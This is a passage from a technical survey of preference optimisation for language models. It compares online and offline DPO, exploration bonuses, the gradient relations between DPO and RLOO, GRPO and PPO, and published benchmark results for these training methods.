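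The theorem doesn't explain the gap in the 2024 experiment. Its offline lower bound applies to any method whose labels cover only the starting policy's responses, including one that fits a reward model to those labels and then samples from the policy. Shuffling the data also shouldn't matter in this setting, because the DPO loss is convex for a linear softmax policy and its minimum doesn't depend on the data's order. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the value of new labels on better-chosen responses, whereas Tang and colleagues found a benefit that depends on how a neural network trains.

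### Experiments on repeated rounds

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and offline DPO on Reddit summaries, using a Pythia policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The offline runs made five passes over the pairs from the first on-policy round, so both methods had the same labeller and initial data. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved greatly over the rounds, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

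They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with another reward model. One of the methods, preference distillation, replaces each yes-or-no label with a win probability computed from the reward gap. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The model's win rate before training was 32.0%.

| Method | Offline, 3 passes | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
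| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |

On-policy DPO overtook the offline run only in its second round, which is consistent with its advantage coming from resampling. But we can't tell from the win rates whether better coverage caused the gains, and three rounds are too few to confirm an exponential rate.

Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, which resets its reference to the latest policy each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5. A version that subtracts part of the already learned reward from each new target kept improving and reached 44.1%. The differences are small, but they are in the direction expected if repeated resets weaken the original model's influence.

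### Responses that the policy almost never gives

With on-policy sampling, the policy can learn only from responses it produces. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of one in a million. If the better response's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.05, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 99.8%. Yet 100,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy have only an 18% chance of including it. Any pair without it contains the common response twice and produces no gradient.

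*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a lower bound for online DPO. For any β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem in which every policy online DPO produces can remain at least 1/8 below the optimum on the RLHF objective for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds of one pair each. The probability of this failure doesn't fall to zero as β shrinks. The formula gives about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. The same argument applies to offline and iterative DPO.

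This is a worst case, in which learning from one response doesn't help with any other. A language model can become more likely to give an unseen response by learning from similar ones. But the first batch in Kim and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation, since it must be at least roughly as large as C. They cite Xie and colleagues' bound, and a 2025 result by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, as evidence that a learner can't avoid needing this much data if it must start by sampling from the reference policy.

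### Exploration bonuses

Three groups proposed almost the same remedy in May 2024. XPO, from Xie and colleagues, adds a term to the DPO loss over all the pairs collected so far:

sum of DPO losses + α·Σ log π_θ(ỹ|x), with each ỹ sampled from π_ref.

Minimising the extra term makes the reference policy's typical responses less likely, which leaves more probability for responses it rarely produces. The coefficient α sets the strength of this effect.

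The term has a precise interpretation. Averaging DPO's reward formula over responses from π_ref gives

β·log Z(x) = average reward under π_ref + β·KL(π_ref‖π*).

The left side is the best achievable value of the RLHF objective on that prompt. In the three-response example, it is 0.42 = 0.30 + 0.12. For a given average reward under π_ref, a larger forward KL means more to gain by moving away from π_ref. The bonus therefore favours policies that fit the labels and imply a high best value. Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism. The policy tries the promising unknown option, which yields either a high reward or a useful correction.

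Suppose again that labellers have compared only A and B. The RLHF optimum and the policy that produces C 97% of the time have the same DPO loss. But the average of log π_θ over the reference policy's responses is −1.15 for the optimum and −3.55 for the other policy, so the bonus favours producing C. Online, a labeller can then compare C with the other responses, and the DPO loss will lower C's probability if C is worse. With a fixed dataset, nobody would make that comparison, so the bonus would just make this failure more likely.

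*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPO, a method that pushes the policy away from a chosen comparison policy in online training and pulls it towards that policy in offline training. The offline version resembles the supervised fine-tuning term that limits likelihood displacement.

The theoretical guarantees for XPO and VPO differ. The number of samples XPO needs grows with 1/ε² and with coverability, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover the policies under consideration. For two responses, coverability is at most 2, however rare one of them is under π_ref. XPO's sample requirement therefore does not grow exponentially with 1/β, unlike online DPO's, although it still grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Xie and colleagues assume that each round of XPO finds the minimum of a loss that is generally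 non-convex. XPO takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from π_ref, because taking both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration. VPO's bound still contains a factor exponential in 1/β.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, derive a similar bonus for their method, SELM. In each round, they sample one new response per prompt, rank it with the two stored responses, and train on the best and worst of the three. Their guarantee covers a version of SELM that is closer to XPO than the tested version is.

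The table compares each method with iterative DPO after three rounds, using length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Bonus | Starting model | Iterative DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 27.33% | 29.35% |
| SELM | Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned | 22.19% | 24.25% |
| SELM | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 33.17% | 34.67% |
| VPO | Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned | 22.19% | 22.15% |

The gains are at most about 2 points, and Xie and colleagues warn that different random seeds can change win rates by 3 to 4 points. XPO also finished with a higher GSM8K score, 76.0% against 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that SELM behaved like iterative DPO with a very small bonus, and that a large bonus could make it too optimistic to be effective. In a separate summarisation test by Cen and colleagues, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but eventually overtook it.

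General chat benchmarks are a weak test of exploration because the starting models can already write reasonable answers to most prompts. A stronger test would use tasks the starting model almost never solves and measure how many labels each method needs to find solutions.

Drawing more responses per prompt is a simpler way to explore. Xie and colleagues compared XPO, which used two responses per prompt, with an existing model trained on the best and worst of eight. The existing model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 31.7%, but lower on ArenaHard, at 23.1% against XPO's 27.2%. Extra samples can reveal moderately rare responses, but drawing eight instead of two raises the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million response on one prompt only from 0.0002% to 0.0008%.

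## When the direct update and two-stage RLHF lead to the same policy

DPO's derivation proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum under ideal conditions. It doesn't show whether the two methods take similar steps towards that optimum, or whether they still agree when the policy or the reward model can't represent it. The steps are easy to compare on a single sampled pair, because both methods then move the weights along the same line.

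### One step on one pair

Suppose the policy samples responses y_1 and y_2 to a prompt. Let Δr be the reward of y_1 minus that of y_2, and let h be the log-ratio of y_1 minus that of y_2. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe a version of RLOO that subtracts β times each response's log-ratio from its reward. With two samples, each result serves as the baseline for the other, and the update is

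½(Δr − βh)·[∇log π_θ(y_1|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_2|x)].

The bracket is also the direction of a DPO update. If the labeller prefers y_1, the methods differ only in the weight in front of it:

- RLOO: ½(Δr − βh)
- DPO: βσ(−βh)
- IPO: (2/β)(½ − βh)
- Reward regression, with the loss (βh − Δr)²: 2β(Δr − βh)

IPO's weight is 4/β times RLOO's weight with the reward gap fixed at ½. Reward regression's weight is 4β times RLOO's, so on fresh pairs with the same reference policy, the steps taken by reward regression and RLOO differ only in size.

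DPO's weight doesn't contain Δr, so the reward gap can affect DPO only through the label. With Bradley-Terry labels, the average weight is β[σ(Δr) − σ(βh)]. If the higher-scoring response always wins, the weight is βσ(−βh) regardless of the gap. The table compares reward gaps of 2 and 0.1 at β = 0.1.

| Reward gap | Margin h | RLOO | DPO, higher score always wins | DPO, average over Bradley-Terry labels |
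|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.45 | 0.027 | −0.021 |
| 0.1 | 20 | −0.95 | 0.012 | −0.036 |

The learning rate can absorb a constant factor, so only the relative weights of the pairs matter. At the start of training, RLOO gives the pair with the larger gap 20 times the weight of the pair with the smaller one. DPO weights them equally if the higher-scored response always wins. At h = 10, DPO is still pushing the near-tied responses apart, while RLOO is already pushing them back together because the KL penalty for separating them exceeds the gain in reward.

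Random Bradley-Terry labels restore most of this information, but they add noise. For a gap of 0.1, each update at h = 0 has a weight of 0.05 in one direction or the other, but the average is 0.0025. Increasing the gap from 5 to 10 barely changes the average weight, from 0.049 to 0.050, whereas RLOO's weight doubles. This limit on the weight can help when a reward model sometimes gives scores that are far too high, since one such score can't dominate a batch of DPO updates.

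The comparison extends to more than two samples because RLOO's update on k responses equals the average of its two-sample updates over all pairs. GRPO differs because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With two responses, its advantages are always +1 and −1, so it discards the size of the gap between the scores, just as DPO does with deterministic labels. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. The two advantages differ by 2.0 when these responses form the whole group, but by only about 0.9 when the group also includes responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2. In DPO, the margin between two responses doesn't depend on what else the policy sampled.

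When an answer checker gives rewards of 0 or 1, RLOO, GRPO and DPO can all update the policy in the same direction. Let ρ be the share of correct responses to a prompt. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, without clipping or a KL penalty, RLOO and GRPO both follow the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. RLOO weights this direction by ρ(1 − ρ) and GRPO by √(ρ(1 − ρ)). DPO with a random correct response and a random incorrect one follows the same direction on average when every margin is zero, but its weight is β/2 for any ρ. A prompt with one correct response in eight therefore gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split prompt in RLOO, 66% in GRPO and 100% in DPO.

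The exact match with RLOO also depends on where the KL penalty is applied. Lambert notes that GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, in which case βh drops out of the pair's weight and the penalty contributes its own gradient. Clipping may matter less, since it took effect less than 5% of the time in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs.

### Sampling pairs so that DPO follows the RLHF gradient

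When the implicit reward gap βh is close to the true gap Δr,

σ(Δr) − σ(βh) ≈ σ′(βh)·(Δr − βh), where σ′(u) = σ(u)σ(−u).

DPO's average weight is then RLOO's multiplied by 2βσ′(βh). Because σ′(βh) falls from 0.25 when βh is 0 to 0.105 when βh is 2, DPO gives too little weight to pairs that the policy has already separated. Sampling those pairs more often can correct this.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, propose a sampler that does so. Ideally, each pair should appear in proportion to π_θ(y_1|x)·π_θ(y_2|x)/σ′(βh). Since 1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u), this distribution splits into ordinary pairs from the policy and pairs from two altered policies. The practical version works as follows:

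1. With probability ½, sample both responses from the current policy.
2. Otherwise, sample one response from a policy proportional to π_θ^(1+β)·π_ref^(−β), which exaggerates what training has changed so far.
3. Sample the other from a policy proportional to π_θ^(1−β)·π_ref^β, which undoes part of the change.
4. Label the pair and make an ordinary DPO update.

After one DPO step in the three-response example with β = 1, B's probability is 0.496. It is 0.68 under the exaggerated policy, and the other altered policy is π_ref.

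The exact sampler requires sums over every possible response to set how often to use the altered policies and how much weight to give each prompt. Feng and colleagues replace these sums with 1, which is reasonable when β is small, and mix the models' logits one token at a time. Generating half of the pairs then requires both models, so sampling takes about 1.5 times as much computation as usual.

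With the exact sampler, Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient equals the gradient of the RLHF objective, up to a constant and a second-order error. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, bound the error. For one prompt, online DPO has the same gradient as a positive multiple of

−(expected reward − β·KL) + (1/(4β))·E[ε·(Δr − βh)²],

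where the average is over pairs from the policy, treated as fixed samples. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and the implicit reward gaps are wrong by at most δ, then |ε| is at most δ/(6√3·σ′(R + δ)). When training starts from π_ref, δ can be as large as R. The bound on |ε| is then 0.04 for R = 0.1, 0.9 for R = 1 and about 1,150 for R = 4. Online DPO is therefore sure to track the RLHF objective only when rewards are small or the policy has already fitted them well.

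The result also requires Bradley-Terry labels. If the response with the higher score is always preferred, the average weight no longer contains σ(Δr), and no choice of pairs can recover the size of the score gap. The correction also disappears if the reference policy is kept equal to the current policy, because both altered policies then equal π_θ.

Feng and colleagues tested the sampler on Llama 3.1 8B with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They set β to 0.1 and used a reward model to label the pairs under the Bradley-Terry assumption. The iterative runs collected new pairs for one full pass over the prompts, while the online runs collected them at every step.

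| Setting | Sampling | Reward | KL | Reward − β·KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |
| Online | Current policy | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Online | Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

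Most of the online gain over ordinary sampling came from a lower KL, with almost the same final reward. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final responses, so these results measure progress on the training objective and can't detect overoptimisation.

The same theory implies that, with random Bradley-Terry labels, a comparison carries the most information when the two responses have similar rewards but very different gradients. The variance of the label is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and only 0.045 when they differ by 3. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one makes the reward gap large, so the labels provide less information about the size of the reward differences.

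### When a model can't represent what it has to learn

Shi and colleagues also compare the final policies. They assume exact optimisation and unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their version of RLHF fits the reward model once, on pairs sampled from π_ref, and then finds the best available policy for that reward model.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model too weak |
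|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF may not |
| Policy too weak | RLHF reaches the best available policy, DPO may not, even online | Either can win |

Their counterexamples use three abstract responses, which can be pictured as a good formal answer, a good casual answer and a bad answer that mixes the two styles. The weak model has one adjustable number, x. It adds x/2 to the formal answer's logit, subtracts x/2 from the casual answer's, and leaves the mixed answer's unchanged. It can therefore make the mixed answer rare only by making one of the good answers much more likely than the other.

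**Only the policy is too weak.** Suppose the formal and casual answers each have a reward of 12 and the mixed answer has a reward of 0, with β = 1, a uniform reference policy and x between −4 and 4. RLHF learns the correct rewards and favours one of the two good answers. At x = 4, the formal answer has a probability of 0.87, the mixed one 0.12 and the casual one 0.02, and the policy scores 9.9 on the RLHF objective. DPO stays at x = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the score is 8. Comparisons between the formal and mixed answers raise x, those between the casual and mixed answers lower it, and an even split of labels between the formal and casual answers keeps it at 0.

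Online DPO also ends at x = 0, even with the PILAF sampler, because of the sigmoid. Once x is slightly positive, the formal answer appears more often than the casual one. In RLOO, the formal answer's advantage over the mixed answer then counts at nearly its full size of 12, which drives x further up. DPO converts this advantage into a win probability, which is at most ½ above an even chance, too little to overcome the push back towards zero. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because its rewards are far too large for PILAF's approximation to hold.

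**Only the reward model is too weak.** Suppose the reward model has only the single number x, while the policy can give the answers any probabilities. By the same symmetry, the fitted reward model gives all three answers the same reward. RLHF therefore stays at the reference policy and scores 8, while DPO reaches the optimum of 11.6. DPO's advantage depends on labels that reflect the true preferences, so online DPO loses it if the same weak reward model supplies the labels.

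Suppose the reward model is too weak to represent the true reward and the policy is too weak to represent the optimal policy. If both can express exactly the same reward functions, RLHF and offline DPO find the same policy, but online DPO can do better. For example, suppose the formal answer has a reward of 24, the casual one 12 and the mixed one 0, and both models have a single parameter, x. RLHF and offline DPO settle at about x = 1.5, with a score of 15.6, because comparisons between the casual and mixed answers keep x low. Online DPO makes the casual answer rarer as it trains, so those comparisons nearly disappear, and it reaches x = 4 with a score of 20.3. However, online DPO receives new labels here and RLHF doesn't. Refitting the reward model on the policy's latest responses might help RLHF in the same way.

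If the two models can express different reward functions, either method can do better, sometimes by accident. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the only available reward function wrongly favours one of two equally good responses. RLHF still scores higher than DPO (0.729 against 0.667), because this mistake makes the policy concentrate on one response and so produce the bad response less often.

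Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on safety prompts with three random seeds. They used a public harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO won when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also won when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially poor reward model. With full-strength models, the results shifted towards RLHF as the reward multiplier rose from 0.4 to 1 to 4, as the error bound predicts.

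They also use the theory to explain older results, not always convincingly. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. But in that experiment, DPO also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier that defined the true reward.

### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues examine the case of a weak policy more closely. They prove that DPO with unlimited data chooses, from the implicit rewards that the policy can express, those that minimise

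Σ n(y, y′)·KL(true preference probability ‖ implied preference probability),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(y, y′) is how often the dataset compares them. This amounts to projecting the true reward onto the set of expressible ones. If the true reward lies outside that set, DPO fits common comparisons well at the expense of rare ones.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy is uniform, with θ = 0. Since the second response is the best, θ should be negative. But suppose that almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first wins 73% of the time, and with β = 1, DPO matches this by setting θ = 1. The probability of the second response, which rarely appears in the data, falls from 0.33 to 0.09. The average reward drops from 1 to 0.85, even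 with unlimited data and labels that reflect the true rewards.

If the dataset mostly compared the first two responses instead, DPO would set θ to −0.5 and the average reward would rise to 1.20. RLHF with the correct rewards would choose a θ of about −1, with an average reward of 1.42. The failure occurs even though the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so good coverage alone doesn't guarantee that DPO improves a policy.

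Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number δ and changes the DPO loss to

−log σ(βh + δ_w − δ_l) + λ·‖average of δ·∇log π_ref‖².

The extra numbers can account for reward differences that the policy can't express. The penalty makes them less likely to account for differences that could change the policy, because a reward that satisfies the constraint exactly would produce no policy gradient at the reference policy. Engineers discard the numbers after training.

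In the example, the constraint requires the first two responses to have the same δ. If δ is 1.5 for those two and 0 for the third, setting βθ = −0.5 reproduces the rewards exactly, because −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. With unlimited data, AuxDPO finds this solution as long as every comparison occurs, regardless of which ones are common. AuxDPO is guaranteed to match RLHF only when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. At β = 1, it moves θ in the same direction as RLHF but only half as far.

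Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model scored 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When trained instead on pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions, it scored 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

These gains don't show that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. A large model has far more weights than its dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients may be linearly independent. In that case, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO can differ from DPO only because the penalty is soft. The extra numbers might also help by fitting mislabelled pairs so that the model's weights don't have to. Training the same models on clean and deliberately corrupted labels would help distinguish these explanations.

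### Simple rewards and complicated policies

A policy may be harder to learn than a reward even if the two models are the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to select each token before the rest of the response exists. In the optimal policy, the preference for a token depends on β·log E[exp(r/β)], where the expectation is over π_ref's continuations after that token. Each token choice therefore depends on both the reward and how π_ref tends to continue the response.

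Shi and colleagues show what this can cost with responses of two tokens. The first token has d features, only k of which affect its reward. A reward model has to find k nonzero weights. The policy's choice of first token also has to account for the second tokens that might follow, so nearly all d of its weights can be nonzero. With n labels, the average squared error in the reward gaps is, ignoring constants:

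- DPO: d/n
- Reward model limited to k nonzero weights: k·log d/n
- Reward model with a penalty on the size of its weights: √(k·log d/n)

For d = 10,000 and k = 10, k·log d is 92, so limiting the reward model to k nonzero weights cuts the labels needed by a factor of about 100. But this estimator has to search over combinations of features, which is impractical at scale. The size penalty is practical but has a weaker guarantee. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO can't beat d/n holds only when n is at least about d², and in that range the guarantee for the size penalty is no better than d/n. The theory therefore establishes an advantage for an ideal reward model, but not for one that engineers would normally train.

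The difference also disappears if both models are linear in features of the whole response, because they then have the same weights to learn. However, in an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

### The generation-verification gap

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that this difference in difficulty explains why two-stage methods usually beat offline ones. They first prove that fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and optimisation is exact. This holds for any number of labels and any coverage, although the version with a reference policy also requires that the policy can represent the optimum.

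They then tested for the gap in a controlled experiment on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, was trained on the same pairs and had one extra linear layer. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. Online and offline DPO used the same loss, settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

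Several explanations fitted the results poorly:

- If extra samples simply made optimisation easier, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
- If reward models gained mainly from more varied data, narrow data should remove their advantage. A round of online DPO still improved the offline policy when every training summary came from the fine-tuned model.
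- If online DPO won only through better regularisation, the gap should close when both methods use the same regulariser. It didn't.

Swamy and colleagues also found that, on held-out pairs, a separate reward model was more accurate than a policy's summed log-probabilities, and that subtracting the reference policy's log-probabilities, as DPO does, reduced accuracy further. The ranking was the same when each reward model was used to choose the best of many new summaries.

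Their preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than writing one. Checking a route through a maze requires only seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas choosing a route requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. If simple functions take fewer examples to learn, the reward model will learn a simple rule for judging responses. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rules, while offline DPO has to search among all policies. Much smaller reward models chose among sampled summaries about as well as models the size of the policy, which is one sign that judging summaries is simple.

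This explanation predicts that online training loses its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement. The policy hadn't reached its limit, because another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

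The results of both tests have other explanations. Limiting summaries to two words leaves far fewer possible responses, so stored pairs cover them better and likelihood displacement can do less harm. With ROUGE-L, a learned reward model probably gives poor labels unless it has memorised the human summaries, and poor labels would remove the benefit of online training under almost any theory.

One of the controls also counts against a purely statistical explanation. When the stored summaries came from the fine-tuned model and GPT-4o labelled them, online DPO starting from that model only matched offline DPO, so learning a reward model brought no gain by itself on responses from the same source. It helped when the reward model scored summaries from the improved policy, which suggests that the source of the responses matters as well as the simplicity of the reward.

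In Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian cycle experiment, a policy learned to recognise valid routes without generating any. This result also weakens the claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because learning them requires solving the harder problem of generation.

Another test is to vary the amount of data. With enough labels, offline DPO should learn the complicated policy directly, and the gap should close. Swamy and colleagues found that the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the share of the dataset used for training. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to identify the best policy. They may be right, but then the experiment couldn't show whether more labels would close the gap.

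## Measured results against PPO, RLOO and GRPO

In theory, either online DPO or reinforcement learning can produce the better policy, depending on the models, the labels and the source of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues compared GRPO with offline, semi-online and online DPO, using the same starting model, prompts and labeller. Many other studies compare reinforcement learning with offline DPO, so their results combine the effects of the loss and of fresh responses.

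### Online DPO and GRPO with the same labeller

Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In mathematics, the problems came from a pool of about 260,000, and an answer checker gave each response a reward of 0 or 1. In chat, a reward model scored responses to 1,000 real user prompts.

The researchers used a simple form of GRPO. They subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and they trained only on responses from the current policy, so clipping had no effect. These choices make their GRPO nearly the same as RLOO.

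The table gives accuracy on Math500, held-out problems from NuminaMath (the training source) and competition problems from AMC23. The semi-online run refreshed the generator every ten updates.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
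| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other on all three tests. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four responses per prompt, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve, so a comparison that used only four would have put DPO three points ahead.

For chat, two judges scored the models on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and ArenaHard. One was GPT-4o and the other was GPT-4-1106, an older model.

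| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 81.6% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

Online DPO beat GRPO on three of the four measures, but GRPO was ahead on ArenaHard with GPT-4o as the judge. Changing the judge on that benchmark reversed the order, and the 95% intervals don't overlap with either judge. The judges' scoring criteria apparently differ, so these scores don't establish that one method is better for chat. The reported errors also leave out variation between training runs.

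The chat scores probably overstate how much the model improved. Online DPO scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2, far above the 43.5% of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a much larger model from the same family, but the same training cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to try several ways of combining chat and maths training, with GPT-4o as the chat judge.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
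|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8% | 61.2% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6% | 57.1% |

Training on chat and mathematics together kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and slightly improved chat scores. The combined runs used far more prompts than the chat-only run, which may partly explain their higher chat scores. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat these runs with GRPO, so it is unknown whether GRPO would lose as much mathematical ability when trained on chat alone.

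The study covers one starting model and one form of GRPO, and includes no PPO runs. The close match in mathematics is good evidence that online DPO can compete with a simple policy gradient, but weaker evidence about larger models or GRPO with several updates per batch.

### Length, entropy and stability

Chat responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher, but mathematics responses became much shorter in some DPO runs with a fixed reference. GRPO's original loss divides each response's contribution by its length. Lanchantin and colleagues found this version less stable, and suggest that the division weakens the gradients from long responses and so biases learning towards short ones.

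Online training also made the policy less varied. The entropy of the next-token distribution is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. In mathematics, it fell sharply under both online DPO and GRPO, even when response length was stable. Measured entropy didn't fall under offline DPO, but the measurement used responses from an older model and may have missed a decline. Entropy fell less in chat. Adding an entropy bonus to DPO, with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.0005, did not reliably keep entropy stable.

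Low entropy can eventually stop either method from learning, because a policy that answers a problem the same way every time no longer produces both right and wrong responses.

Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to online DPO did not help in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the preferred responses did not lose much probability, so there was little for the term to correct. This suggests that fresh responses reduce likelihood displacement. But every batch contained new responses already likely under a recent policy, so the measurement might not show a fall in the probability of earlier responses.

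DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. Adam divides a weight's average gradient by that gradient's recent size plus epsilon. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ gives 99% of a full step, while an epsilon of 10⁻⁴ gives about 1%. DPO's gradients shrink as the policy separates preferred responses from rejected ones, and a very small epsilon undoes much of that shrinkage. The researchers used 10⁻⁴ in mathematics and 10⁻⁸ in chat. A larger epsilon slows learning, but they found that a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping could compensate.

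### The PPO comparisons of 2024

Two earlier studies established the view that PPO is better than DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared PPO with both offline and iterative DPO. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety, and Code Llama 34B for programming. A separate reward model scored the dialogue responses. The programming rows show the share of problems solved within several attempts.

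| Measure | Fine-tuned model | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on safety prompts | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, interview-level programming | 10.1% | – | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Training DPO iteratively on new responses closed more than half of the dialogue gap between offline DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's dialogue responses won 36% of comparisons against iterative DPO's, lost 28% and tied the rest. On safety, iterative DPO matched PPO's share of safe responses but was much less helpful.

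PPO's lead was largest in programming, where test cases supplied almost perfect labels. Even there, PPO and iterative DPO differed in both loss and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone. For APPS, DPO's pairs came from five programs per problem, sampled from the base model. When all five failed, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. PPO trained throughout on programs sampled from the latest version of its own model.

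PPO also needed careful tuning. With batches of 64, it cut the model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference policy raised it to 44.4%.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on five datasets of preference pairs. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs. PPO had the higher average score over 11 benchmarks on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. All the DPO runs were offline, so the 0.7-point difference includes any benefit PPO got from training on fresh responses.

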